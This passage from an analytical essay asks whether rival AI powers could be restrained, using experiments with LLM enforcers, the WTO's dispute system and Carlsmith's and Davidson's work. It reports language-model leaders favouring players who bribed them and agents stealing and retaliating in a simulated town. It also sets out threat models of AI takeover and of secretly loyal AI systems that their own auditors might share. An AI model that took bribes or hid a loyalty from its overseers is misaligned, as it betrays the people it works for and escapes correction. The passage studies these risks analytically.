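where Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, S is the sanction and p is the chance of receiving it. Suppose that a firm earns 1,000 per round by competing and 1,300 by colluding. The first fine would be 35 percent of 1,300, or 455. It deters collusion only if the firm expects it at least 66 percent of the time, since 300/455 is about 0.66. Once the fine rises to 75 percent, or 975, a 31 percent chance is enough.

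The researchers judged the outcome by some of the same measures that the program used to detect collusion: how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each good. Firms could therefore have learned to avoid these patterns and overcharge customers in some other way. The lower profits suggest that customers did benefit, but the fines also reduced profits.

The enforcer in this experiment was a fixed program that no firm could bribe. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) used a language model as the enforcer instead. In each of 4,320 public goods games, five agents played 15 rounds, with 10 points each per round. One of them was the leader throughout and could fine the others. In some games, players could also offer one another money, and the leader could accept an offer and still fine whoever made it.

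The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5. These are much newer than the models in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, but neither is its developer's strongest. Leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna were more lenient towards players who paid them. When told to maximise only their own earnings, these leaders fined free riders an average of 7.7 points, but only 1.8 if the free rider had made an offer. Telling them to put the group's earnings first lowered these averages to 2.3 and 0.7 but did not remove the favouritism.

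Such leniency can make free riding more profitable than contributing. Suppose that each point contributed returns half a point to its contributor, so that contributing all 10 points loses 5. A free rider who expects a fine of 7.7 points does better to contribute, but one who pays the leader a 1-point bribe and expects a fine of 1.8 loses only 2.8, and does better to keep free riding and bribing.

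Publishing everyone's contributions, offers and fines did not solve the problem. With GPT-5.6 Luna, allowing payments reduced the group's earnings by 5.5 to 8.4 percent when the record was private, and by 8.4 to 20.2 percent when it was public. This is probably partly because players could also see from the public record that bribes worked. No player could remove or punish the leader.

With Claude Haiku 5.5, by contrast, players hardly ever offered bribes, and leaders did not reward those who did. Allowing payments still led leaders who cared only about their own earnings to raise fines by about a quarter, and the group's earnings fell by 11.5 percent. An honest leader can therefore still punish so much that the group loses more than it gains. Every group in the experiment had a leader, so the results can't show whether a corrupt or severe leader is worse than having no leader.

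*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) looked at a dishonest enforcer in a simulated town where agents running on Grok could steal, attack one another and set fire to buildings. In one study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the platform that checked everyone's actions. There were no crimes when that organisation was honest. When it cheated, it allowed 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against innocent agents. None of the other agents tried to remove the cheating organisation's agents, although the rules let them propose it.

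Hyland-Wood and colleagues also tested a shared record that every organisation checked for itself and that blocked forbidden actions before they took effect. In ten runs with this record, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions. Two of the researchers had designed the underlying protocol, though they registered their plans in advance and published their data. The agents had no way to attack the protocol.

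Sanctions imposed after a crime worked much less well in the town. One agent, whose instructions encouraged crime, committed at least 86 percent of all crimes in one study and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the sanctioned agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Offenders also retaliated against the agents who had reported them. More reliable proof of guilt seemed to reduce crime among the other agents, so the threat of sanctions may restrain most of a population but not its most dangerous member.

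### When the victims cannot punish

Players in these games are usually about equally strong, so punishing a free rider takes few tokens. In the four-player game, free riding gains a player 12 tokens. The other three can cancel this gain by spending 4 in total, since each token they spend removes three. If the free rider were so strong that each token spent removed only a tenth of a token, they would have to spend 120, but they have only 72 between them. Humans could easily be this weak relative to an AI power.

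Punishers in the public goods games also benefit from the contributions they enforce, whereas an AI power that stopped supporting humans would take nothing from the other three AI powers. Suppose all the contributions in the four-player game went to a fifth person who had no tokens and no vote. A player who contributed everything would then lose 20 tokens instead of 12, and only the fifth person would be worse off when someone stopped contributing. People sometimes punish on behalf of others, and the threat of such punishment can raise contributions. But a self-interested AI agent would have even less reason to spend resources on a sanction that helps only humans than on one that also helps itself.

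The experiment on collusion is closest to this case, because the customers who lose from collusion cannot act in the game. A written rule did not protect them, but an enforcer acting on their behalf did. However, that enforcer could take all of a firm's profit or set its production to zero, and the firms could not resist. An enforcer for four AI powers would need similar strength against each of them, and it would have to stay honest when they offered it bribes.

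Even in the games with peer punishment, the experimenter's software acts as a central body. When a player spends a token on punishment, the software takes three tokens from the target, who cannot refuse. It also prevents players from stealing one another's tokens or hiding what they contributed. These experiments therefore show what peers do when a central body makes every punishment take effect. The simulated town's shared record worked without a trusted host, but any action the record rejected did not happen. Outside a simulation, a shared record could reject an invalid payment in the same way, but it could not stop an AI's machines from driving onto someone's farm.

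## The World Trade Organization: a shared judge without a police force

A court can rule that an AI's machines trespassed on someone's farm, but somebody else has to make the machines' owner pay. The World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members have agreed to limit tariffs and other trade barriers, has divided judging from enforcement in this way since 1995. Its judges decide whether a member has broken the rules, and the member that was harmed carries out the punishment. The WTO has operated both with and without a working appeals court.

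### Why a shared judgement might be enough

In *What Is Law?* (2012), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast ask whether a community can have law without a central enforcer. Their model has one seller and two buyers. The seller sometimes has a chance to save money in a way that harms one of the buyers. Suppose cheating once saves the seller 3.5 and each sale earns it 2.5. If only the cheated buyer stays away for a round, the seller loses 2.5 and still comes out ahead. If both stay away, it loses 5, more than it saved. A boycott therefore deters cheating only if the buyer who wasn't cheated joins in.

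The buyers also disagree about what counts as cheating. One keeps no stocks and regards a delivery two days late as a serious breach, while the other hardly notices. Hadfield and Weingast therefore add a judge who cannot punish anyone but publicly classifies acts as wrongful or not. Both buyers then know when to stop buying from the seller, and the seller knows which acts will make them stop.

The second buyer still needs a reason to give up a round of trade. In the model, it joins the boycott because refusing would show that it no longer thinks the judge's rules serve its interests. The others would then expect no more boycotts, and the seller would cheat freely.

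Patient members can benefit from accepting a judge they often disagree with. Suppose a purchase is worth 10 to a buyer, the price is 6, and an undeterred seller makes one purchase in five worthless. The buyer earns 2 per round on average, which it gives up by boycotting. Preventing all the cheating would add 2 to every later round, which is worth 18 today if δ, the weight on the next round, is 0.9. Joining is therefore worthwhile if the judge condemns at least one in nine of the acts that the buyer regards as cheating. If δ is 0.5, the later gains are worth only 2, and the judge would have to condemn all of them.

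Hadfield and Weingast derive several conditions from the model:

- The rules are general and stable enough for members to predict rulings on cases that have not yet arisen.
- Judges apply the rules as announced, and to future conduct.
- One body has the last word, because members who get different answers will not act together.
- The judges are neutral, and their reasoning would lead anyone who followed it to the same answer.
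- Proceedings are public, and the injured party can put its case.
- The rules protect everyone whose help is necessary for punishment.

The last condition is a problem for humans. Hadfield and Weingast note that if two members of an elite can deter the seller by themselves, the rules can ignore harm to a peasant. Similarly, four AI powers that needed no human help to punish one another could run a court that settled their own disputes well but never heard a human complaint.

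Second-order free riding is also absent from the model only because deterrence requires both buyers. If any two of three AI powers could deter the fourth, each could hope the other two would do it.

### From complaint to retaliation

The WTO asks less of its members than this, because only the member that brought the case punishes the offender. A dispute goes through six steps:

1. A government asks another for consultations. Companies and private citizens cannot bring cases.
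2. If talks fail, usually after 60 days, it asks for a panel. The accused government can block the first request but not the second.
3. The panel, normally three people, hears both sides and rules.
4. Either side can appeal to the Appellate Body, which, according to Murrill, in *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*, can uphold, modify or reverse the panel's legal interpretations. The members then adopt the result unless all of them, including the winner, agree not to.
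5. The loser gets a reasonable time to comply, which is normally no more than 15 months.
6. If it does not comply or offer acceptable compensation, the winner can ask for permission to withdraw trade benefits from it. Their yearly value must not exceed the yearly harm. If the loser objects to the amount, arbitrators set it.

Brazil has just reached the second step, requesting a panel, in a case against the United States. It is challenging an extra duty of 25 percent on most Brazilian products and another of 12.5 percent that followed an American inquiry into forced labour. The two governments held unsuccessful consultations in September 2026. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that the United States objected to a panel on 24 November, so Brazil will have to ask again.

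The cap on retaliation helps to prevent trade wars, but it makes the system a weak deterrent. The winner also gets nothing for the years before retaliation begins. Suppose a tariff is worth 300 a year to the government that imposes it and harms a trading partner by 200 a year. If the case takes four years, the offender gains 1,200 before anyone punishes it. Even if the partner then retaliates up to the cap and takes away 200 a year, the offender still gains 100 a year by keeping the tariff.

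If ten partners lose 20 each but only one brings a case, the retaliation is 20 rather than 200. *Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma, 2026) cites research showing that governments often do stay out of disputes in which they have a clear economic interest, because they would share the benefits of a victory but pay for their own participation.

### Antigua's $21 million

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with fewer than 100,000 people, had built an online casino industry. In March 2003 it complained that the United States had broken its WTO commitments through laws that kept these casinos from serving American customers. The Appellate Body upheld an important part of the complaint in April 2005. The United States had until April 2006 to comply, and in March 2007 a second panel found that it had not.

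Antigua asked for permission to retaliate by $3.443 billion a year. The United States said the harm was no more than $500,000. Antigua assumed that compliance would have opened the whole American market for online gambling, while the arbitrators assumed that it would have opened only betting on horse races. In December 2007 they set the amount at $21 million a year, which was 0.6 percent of Antigua's request and less than the American economy produced in a minute.

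Antigua could hardly have used tariffs to inflict even this loss. Suppose a small country stops buying goods worth $40 million a year from a large one. If it pays 10 percent more elsewhere, it loses $4 million. If the large country's exporters find other customers at a price 1 percent lower, they lose $400,000. The small country then loses a dollar for every ten cents its target loses, the same ratio that made punishment hopeless for the weak players in the public goods game.

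The arbitrators therefore allowed Antigua to suspend American intellectual property rights instead. Selling American films or software without paying the owners would have punished the United States and earned Antigua money. The WTO's members gave formal permission in January 2013. American officials warned that using it would frighten off foreign investors, and more than a decade later Antigua had not used it.

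Brazil, a much larger country, did better in a dispute over American cotton subsidies. After it won the right to retaliate by several hundred million dollars a year, including against intellectual property, the United States agreed in 2010 to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton farmers, but kept most of the subsidies for the time being. Benin and Chad, whose farmers also grew cotton, were only third parties in the case and won no right to retaliate. A shared judge can help a strong victim get a private settlement while the offence continues to harm weaker victims.

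### How one member emptied the appeals court

Before 1995, under the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, a losing government could block a ruling. The WTO's founders removed this veto, and they created the Appellate Body partly to reassure governments that feared bad rulings. But they decided that a panel's ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, and that new appeal judges need the consent of every member. Together, these rules made it possible for losing governments to block rulings again.

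The Appellate Body has seven seats, and three judges must hear each appeal. The United States began to block appointments in 2017. *U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear* (2020) reports that two judges' terms ended on 10 December 2019, leaving only one judge, whose term ended in 2020. A government that loses a case can still appeal, which trade lawyers call "appealing into the void", and because nobody can hear the appeal, the ruling never becomes binding.

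The WTO counted 32 such appeals by April 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *Appellate Body*. The tactic affects a large share of cases because losing governments already tended to appeal. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024) cites an estimate that parties appealed about 90 percent of 105 recent panel rulings.

The United States complains that the judges went beyond their powers. A summary by Japan's trade ministry, METI, includes objections that they missed the 90-day deadline for deciding appeals, gave opinions on issues they did not need to settle, and treated their own reports as precedents. In November 2026 the United States said it had identified 56 examples of judges creating new rights and obligations between 2000 and 2019. In terms of Hadfield and Weingast's model, the United States had decided that the judge's classifications no longer matched its own well enough.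 No neutral body could settle that disagreement, because it was about the judges who had the final say.

In January 2026 a WTO panel ruled against American tax credits that favoured domestic products. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) describes the ruling as evidence that members who demand new limits on others' subsidies can break existing limits without meaningful consequence. According to *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026), on 24 February the United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time and also appealed the ruling to that body, which had no members because of the American blocks.

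Other members also take advantage of the lack of a working appeals body. At the same February meeting, the European Union complained that Indonesia had turned down offers of arbitration in a dispute over raw materials and then filed an appeal that nobody could hear. But EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026) shows that the EU also rejected a panel's findings in another dispute and put off its detailed objections until an appeal could be heard. Once a strong member has disabled the appeals stage, even members who want it restored have a reason to exploit its absence.

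By 24 November 2026, the proposal to fill the seats had failed 102 times, although 132 members supported it. Members had recently discussed making panel rulings final, which would stop countries from blocking them by appealing to the vacant Appellate Body. But this change would also normally need the consent of every member, including the United States.

### What survived

In March 2020 the EU and 15 other members agreed to set up their own appeals system, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA* explains that both sides agree in advance to arbitrate any appeal. Three arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten hear the appeal and have 90 days to issue a binding decision. In 2022 arbitrators decided a dispute between the EU and Colombia about frozen fries in 76 days. Arbitrators later decided a dispute between the EU and China about intellectual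 property, reversing parts of the panel's ruling. Large powers can therefore accept a common judge without being forced to.

By September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026), the MPIA had 62 members that accounted for 60.4 percent of world trade. It guarantees an appeal only when both parties to a dispute are members. If countries traded with each other in proportion to their shares of world trade, about 36 percent of world trade would be between two members. The United States and India have not joined. *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* reports India's argument that a group of willing members undermines the principle of consensus.

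WTO Plurilaterals also cites a study by the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, which found that MPIA members had imposed fewer trade barriers on one another. This suggests the arrangement eases tensions, but governments already less inclined to raise barriers may have been more willing to join.

Governments have also kept bringing complaints. MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026) counts 13 complaints in 2025, up from 10 in 2024. *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026) attributes six of the 2025 complaints to American tariffs. Over a longer period, however, complaints have fallen. Comerma's data show 51 complaints against China, the EU, Russia and the United States from 2016 to 2020, and 30 from 2021 to September 2025. Complaints against the United States fell from 32 to 9. Part of this fall reflects the unusual number of complaints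 about tariffs in Donald Trump's first term, but governments may also see less point in suing a member that can appeal into the void.

In Comerma's data, parties had resolved about 47 percent of the complaints against these four powers since 1995. That figure includes complaints that governments withdrew, so it does not measure how often the powers complied. Some cases also remain unresolved because both sides agree to delay them. Third World Network reports that Taiwan and India have repeatedly asked for more time before members consider a 2023 ruling in Taiwan's favour. A winner may prefer delay to pressing for adoption and having the loser file an appeal that no one can hear.

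The shared definition of what counts as a violation has lasted better than the Appellate Body, the court that produced it. IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* describes how panels still treat that court's decisions as authoritative. But those decisions are aging, and nobody can settle new questions for all members.

Some members have also moved back towards judging and punishing violations themselves. The law firm Freshfields describes changes to EU and British law that allow sanctions against a government that loses before a panel and then blocks the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer functions. The EU can now restrict services and intellectual property as well as impose tariffs. These laws make the tactic less attractive, mainly to countries that need the European or British market.

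### How far the comparison reaches

The WTO's decline is mixed evidence on whether cooperation needs a top tier. Most members still use common rules, and members that account for most trade have replaced the missing court among themselves. But although any member could formally block appointments to the court, only a very strong one could keep doing so against 132 others. Each of the four AI powers might be that strong, and if one left the court, an arrangement among the other three would not bind it.

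Governments also have reasons to cooperate that AI powers might lack. They need foreign goods and customers, and many belong to the same alliances. A trade dispute rarely threatens anyone's existence, so a government can usually accept losing one and wait for the next.

AI powers would also act much faster. Antigua waited four years and nine months to learn how much it could retaliate. A power that doubled its output every year would have grown about 27-fold in that time, so a sanction equal to the original harm might no longer matter to it. AI judges might rule within minutes, but a losing power could still reject the ruling or block the appointment of new judges.

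Breaches by AI powers would also be harder to detect. A government can hardly keep a tariff secret, because importers have to know what they owe. But an AI power could secretly steal a rival's software or divert electricity, and a court cannot rule on conduct that nobody can prove. Even among states, Comerma notes, scholars argue that China has redesigned its industrial policies to make them harder to challenge. A fall in complaints may therefore mean that members are hiding their breaches better.

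The largest difference from a trade dispute is that the victim of an AI power might not survive to retaliate. The WTO lets an offence continue while the case proceeds, because the victim can recover from a few years of lost sales. If an AI power used those years to seize the weapons or power stations that others needed to resist it, permission to retaliate would come too late. A court for AI powers would need the power to stop some actions before they happened, which the WTO has never had.

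Humans would also need the right to bring their own cases to an AI court. Without it, they would have to persuade an AI power to complain for them, just as companies and workers harmed by a foreign tariff have to persuade their government. Even with that right, they would need some benefit they could withdraw from an AI that lost, such as the copyright protection that Antigua could withdraw from the United States.

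## Agents that threats cannot deter, and the dangers of controlling them

Humans can restrain an AI by withdrawing a benefit only if the AI wants that benefit more than whatever it gains by breaking the rules. Fines, boycotts and retaliation likewise work only if the AI cares more about what it would lose than what it would gain. In *Can goodness compete?*, a public talk from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers agents that might always care more about the gain. Like Bostrom, he worries that competition rewards agents that give up consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak for power.

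Carlsmith doesn't expect human workers to be able to compete with advanced AI, but human values might do well anyway. Parents who aren't strong can hire a strong guard for their children, and humans could similarly have capable AIs working for them. That requires engineers to solve alignment. Carlsmith supposes they have and asks whether good values would still be at a disadvantage.

### Races that agreement can stop

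Some contests, such as arms races and a wasteful race into space, leave everyone worse off than necessary. Bostrom thought a good singleton could prevent both.

Suppose two powers each own half of a galaxy worth 100 and compete for an empty galaxy next to it, also worth 100. They divide the new galaxy in proportion to what each spends on getting there. A power that spends c while its rival spends d ends up with

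50 − c + 100c/(c + d).

If each chooses the best reply to the other, both spend 25. Each then keeps 25 of the old galaxy and gets 50 of the new one, for a total of 75. If they had agreed to split the new galaxy equally instead of racing, each would have had 100.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such races, because nobody wants the waste and better technology may make promises easier to verify. Sanctions can help too. If one power kept the agreement and put no resources into the race, the other could take the whole new galaxy using almost none of its own and end up with about 150. A reliable sanction of more than 50 would remove that temptation, and both powers would welcome it.

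### Copying a rival's strategy

A harder problem arises if good values are themselves a handicap. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, they are not, because agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano introduced this assumption to discussions of AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019).

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts a player. If the second player had a plan that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same plan. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such plan.

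Something similar may hold for AI powers. An AI that wants happy people and an AI that wants paperclips both need energy, computers and defences. The first can act like the second until its resources are safe, and then use them differently. Suppose nine of ten equally strong AI powers have good values. If those nine copy the tenth, each has the same prospects as the tenth, so together they should keep about 90 percent of all resources. Shulman's Eudaimonians, who postpone happy lives until they have settled the most distant galaxies, follow this plan.

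Much of the optimism about a multipolar world depends on this assumption. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer many AIs to one partly because some of them would side with humanity. But if those AIs grew even slightly more slowly than the rest, their share of total power would shrink towards zero.

### Strategies that good agents cannot copy

Christiano and Carlsmith both list many ways the assumption could fail. One is that an agent with moral limits, such as refusing to lie, steal or break promises, has fewer strategies available than one that will do anything. Some strategies may also cause the harm that a good agent wants to prevent. For example, if the most productive workforce suffered, an AI power that cared about suffering would have to accept either the suffering or lower output. Carlsmith doubts that the success of liberal democracies settles whether moral limits put an agent at a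 disadvantage, because democracies have competed with few alternatives and for only a couple of centuries.

An AI power that protects humans has another disadvantage, because it must guard their air, water and cities while a rival without humans can use everything for fighting. Suppose both have 100 units of resources and the protector needs 10 for its humans. In Hirshleifer's formula for armed contests, the protector then wins 47 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1, but only 37 percent if it is 5. The rival can also threaten the humans directly, and the protector has no similar target to threaten in return.

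Some agents may not care whether their successors share their values. An AI power that does care must test every upgrade for changes in its values. If an upgrade takes ten weeks and testing takes one more, the careful power completes ten upgrades in 110 weeks and the indifferent one completes eleven. An agent that doesn't stop to ask whether it is making a mistake has a similar advantage. Bad values may also be easier to spread by persuasion than good ones.

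Recklessness can help as well, even between agents that both plan carefully. Suppose two powers could each rush to build a weapon that would let one of them rule, and that rushing succeeds 60 percent of the time and otherwise kills everyone. The cautious power values its own rule at 10, its rival's rule at 7 and extinction at 0. The reckless power values its own rule at 10 and everything else at 0, so it will rush if the cautious power merely waits. The cautious power's options are:

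- **Rush first:** 0.6 × 10 = 6.
- **Wait while the rival rushes:** 0.6 × 7 = 4.2.
- **Give in at once:** 7, because the rival no longer needs to rush.

A reckless power can win by threatening to risk everyone's destruction, because it doesn't mind extinction any more than defeat. For a cautious power, taking that risk would be worse than losing, so it gives in and can't copy the threat.

### Agents that only want to grow

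Carlsmith's main example is an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. He follows Shulman in calling such agents locusts, though he now regrets the term because it makes them sound like pests. Suppose an agent could reach the next galaxy 1 percent faster by burning most of the resources in this one. A locust would burn them, because it has no other use for them. An AI that wants paperclips would rather turn the galaxy into paperclips, so it would gladly sign an agreement that nobody burns galaxies.

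In the earlier example, a locust would spend all 50 of its resources on the race. The other power does best by spending about 21 in reply. It then keeps 29 of the old galaxy and wins 29 of the new one. The locust takes the remaining 71 of the new galaxy.

A deal might still be possible if the locust cared only about territory. It would demand at least 71 percent of the new galaxy, since it could get that much by racing. The other power would accept, because a deal would save the resources it would have used in the race.

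| Situation | What the other power ends up with |
|---|---|
| Agreement with a similar power | 100 |
| Race against a similar power | 75 |
| Agreement with a locust that wants only territory | At most 79 |
| Race against a locust | 59 |

Even this deal fails if the locust also values burning resources for its own sake. Similarly, a power in an arms race that likes building weapons has no reason to accept a limit on them.

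Carlsmith concedes that he is choosing the rival to suit the argument. It is easy to find values that have an advantage over good ones, but people may never build an AI with those values. AI powers could also move towards them gradually, however. An AI power might at first want growth as a means to other goals. If a version that also values growth a little for its own sake grows slightly faster, competition favours that version, and then one that values growth slightly more. Errors in training or copying would produce these variations without anyone having to intend the result.

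### From punishing to preventing

Sanctions can have some effect on a locust, an agent that wants only to grow, because others can threaten to destroy what it has built. But a rule that makes it share its income slows its growth, so only a very large threat will make it comply. The threat also works only while others are strong enough to carry it out.

Suppose four AI powers start out equal, and one ignores a rule that slows the others. If it grows by 10 percent per period and they grow by 9 percent, it becomes stronger than the other three combined after about 120 periods. If they grow by only 5 percent, it takes 24 periods. After that, the others can no longer count on defeating it, so they would do better to act much earlier.

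Some agents do not respond to threats at any stage. A program that copies itself without looking ahead cannot act on a warning. An AI that expects its owner to delete it no matter what it does loses nothing more by defecting, which is one reason Salib and Goldstein want to give AIs property. The farms in Chassang's model could restrain agents of this kind by refusing to trade with them, but only because those agents needed trading partners.

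Somebody would therefore have to stop such agents from arising or growing strong. Carlsmith mentions a ban on creating them, and limits on reproduction, military power, space settlement and even technological progress. He finds these measures frightening, and compares them to the Greek myth of Cronus, who swallowed his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. Prevention requires an enforcer to judge what an agent might become before the agent has harmed anyone, whereas an enforcer that punishes can wait for a breach and prove it.

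Such judgements would produce many errors. Suppose companies create a million AIs, of which 100 are dangerous, and a test identifies 99 percent of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The body would catch 99 dangerous AIs, miss one, and block 9,999 harmless ones. The missed AI could undo the whole effort if it multiplied quickly, whereas a thief whom the police miss takes only some property.

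The tests would also have to continue indefinitely, because an AI that passes can change later. Some pessimists think that competition arises wherever things vary and some variants spread better than others, and that preventing it would therefore require totalitarian control at every level, down to the programs inside each machine. Carlsmith thinks milder limits may be enough, because only some kinds of competition are dangerous, but he is not sure that even those limits are feasible.

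### Who could seize the enforcer

A body that could inspect every AI and stop it from growing would be very dangerous if the wrong people controlled it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a few people, or even one, might use AI to take over a state. If AI systems that obey one person replace the soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to cooperate, that person no longer needs anyone's consent, and after the coup can do without even loyal supporters.

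The loyalty can also be secret. The head of an AI project could order its AI workforce to build a next generation that is secretly loyal to that person. Each generation would then build the next in the same way, until secretly loyal systems ran the army. Davidson and colleagues argue that this is harder to prevent when there is only one leading project. Outsiders would know too little to find the hidden loyalty, and the project's own auditing AIs might share it. If several projects were about equally capable, their systems could watch one another.

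Their report is about coups within a country, and it notes that other countries could stop the new rulers from making their control permanent. With a top-level enforcer for the whole world, there would be no outside power to do this. Even a 0.1 percent chance of a permanent takeover each year would add up to about 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years. Risk would also accumulate in a world of rival powers if there were some chance each year that one of them would permanently conquer the others. So the enforcer has to be safer than the rivalry it replaces for as long as it lasts.

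*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, adds that a single seat of power attracts people who will do anything to get it, as well as attacks and extortion from outside. If four powers each hold a quarter of the world's resources, an attacker who captures one of them gains a quarter of what they would gain by capturing a body that controls all four. That body would have to be four times as hard to capture to be no more attractive a target.

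Rivals might also start a war to stop anyone from creating the enforcer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model of how much a lead is worth. The leading AI can defeat the next one before it is ready if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the next AI is behind. In one of their examples, the average lag is 15 days (taking days as the unit), an attack takes about 30 days to prepare and a defence about 3. The chance that the leader ends up alone is then about 0.3 percent. If the average lag were 30 days and nothing else changed, the chance would be about 75 percent. A state that saw a rival's lead growing in this way might well attack while it still could, even if the rival promised to use its lead only to enforce good rules.

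### Error and stagnation

Even an honest enforcer could be wrong, and it would have no rivals to show that another approach worked better. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that a single organisation would also test its systems less thoroughly than many would, so an AI could deceive it more easily. If each testing team has a 50 percent chance of spotting a hidden flaw, five independent teams will all miss it only about 3 percent of the time.

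Large institutions also tend to expand their own roles. The post's example is the US boards that approve medical and social research, whose growing demands have slowed it. Guilds and monopolies have often kept out newcomers who would have done better, and Carlsmith fears that an enforcer would do the same on a larger scale.

Carlsmith's deepest worry about stagnation is moral. He thinks today's moral views are incoherent and incomplete, and he wants people and their successors to be able to learn things that would make people today uncomfortable. Limits meant to keep good values from losing could preserve bad ones. For example, a body founded in 1800 to enforce the great powers' shared values might well have protected slavery.

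The Foresight post adds that rule by a single power has historically gone together with totalitarianism and even genocide. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because no government has ever ruled the world, and most free countries also have one government with a monopoly on force. A world enforcer could copy their elections and courts, but people would have no other country to flee to, a drawback that Bostrom also recognised.

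### Narrow mandates and divided control

One reply is to agree on limits before any power wants growth for its own sake. A locust would not accept limits on locusts, but every other power has reason to. In the galaxy example, the other power ends up with 59 if it races against a locust and 100 if it shares with a power like itself. If all existing powers foresee this, they can agree never to create locusts and to act together against anyone who does. A coalition might enforce the ban without a separate body above it, though each member would be tempted to leave enforcement to the others.

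The ban could also be narrow. It might forbid only AIs that value growth for its own sake, weapons that could destroy everything, and attacks on what humans need to live, while allowing all other competition. Today's economies work somewhat like this, since the law forbids violence and theft but lets firms take one another's customers. If the enforcer decided only a few questions, its mistakes and outdated values would do less damage.

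Even an enforcer with a short list of prohibitions would have to be powerful. To be sure nobody is secretly training a forbidden AI, inspectors would need access to every large data centre, and they could use that access to spy on anything else there. The enforcer would also have to be strong enough to stop any power that refused to comply. A narrow mandate therefore protects well against honest officials who want to do too much, but poorly against someone who has already captured the enforcer.

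Dividing control deals with that danger more directly. For any centralised AI project, Davidson and colleagues recommend oversight by several public bodies, and ideally by allied countries. No single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and governments should buy military AI from several suppliers. Different teams should write an AI's rules, produce its training data and train it, so that nobody acting alone can insert a secret loyalty. Suppose a takeover needs three bodies to cooperate, and each has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt. If those chances are independent, the chance that all three are corrupt is 0.1 percent. If all three rely on the same AI, and that AI has a 10 percent chance of being secretly disloyal, the chance that all three are compromised is at least 10 percent.

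Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to taking over. They advise against centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. They accept that centralising might reduce those risks by slowing the race between developers, allowing more spending on safety and making AI harder to steal. Preventing the creation of agents that no later threat could deter might be another reason to centralise, but only if the safeguards were in place before the central body gained its powers.

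### How well defence works in space

Agents that want only to grow are less dangerous if they cannot take what others hold. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge considers wars between galaxies full of advanced civilisations, including ones run by rogue AIs. Millidge, who says he is not a physicist, concludes that defenders mostly have the advantage.

An extract in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that invasion ships are at a disadvantage because they have to carry the fuel they need to slow down, although equipment at home can accelerate them. By the standard rocket formula, a ship travelling at half the speed of light, with exhaust leaving at a tenth of the speed of light, needs 243 tonnes at launch for every tonne that arrives at rest. The defender's factories are already at the destination.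 A projectile needs no braking fuel, but defenders who see it coming may only have to push it slightly off course. Lasers give no warning, but they can't follow a target that moves during the millions of years the light takes to arrive.

If this is right, locusts could not conquer galaxies that others had already settled and fortified, but they could still win the race for empty ones. Burning more resources might not help them much in that race, because even probes launched with few resources might travel at close to the speed of light, and going a fraction of a percent faster would then matter little. The greatest danger to defenders may be the decay of empty space into a different state, which physicists have considered as a possibility. The change would destroy everything as it spread, and distance would not stop it. If an agent could trigger it deliberately, the defences of individual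 galaxies would be useless, and someone would have to police every place where it could be done.

Distance gives people on Earth no such protection, and the four AI powers would probably settle who controls humanity's resources long before any of them reached another galaxy.

### What a competitive world might keep

Carlsmith also asks whether a world of locusts would be worthless. Its inhabitants would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outthink one another, so they would be extremely intelligent. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, they might be conscious. They might need to cooperate, and their strategies might keep changing, like species in an ecosystem, instead of converging on a single strategy. Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure and beauty, and notes that agents that cooperate with one another need not be kind to the weak.

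Millidge (2026) is more optimistic in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*. Plankton compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean, yet no single kind has replaced the others. Once a species becomes common, its rivals and predators gain more by adapting to it, which reduces its advantage. Millidge argues that human kindness also came from competition, because groups that cooperate defeat individuals who don't. Anger and envy are also useful in this account because they make people punish defectors and resist anyone who becomes too powerful.

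Millidge lists conditions for this, including roughly equal power, repeated dealings, good memories and gains from trade. Agents must also be unable to work out exactly when cheating would benefit them, so that they rely on general rules such as not stealing. AIs might not meet several of these conditions. They could merge instead of trading, or calculate when best to defect in each case. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the talk makes a related point about friendship, play and curiosity, arguing that a sufficiently capable AI could work out when to behave like a friend and do so strategically, without caring about friendship.

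Even if Millidge is right that cooperative values would develop, they would develop mainly among agents that could help or hurt one another. Millidge argues that an agent much more powerful than the others can do as it likes. Powerful AIs could therefore become honest and even affectionate with one another while humans lost their resources, safety and influence.

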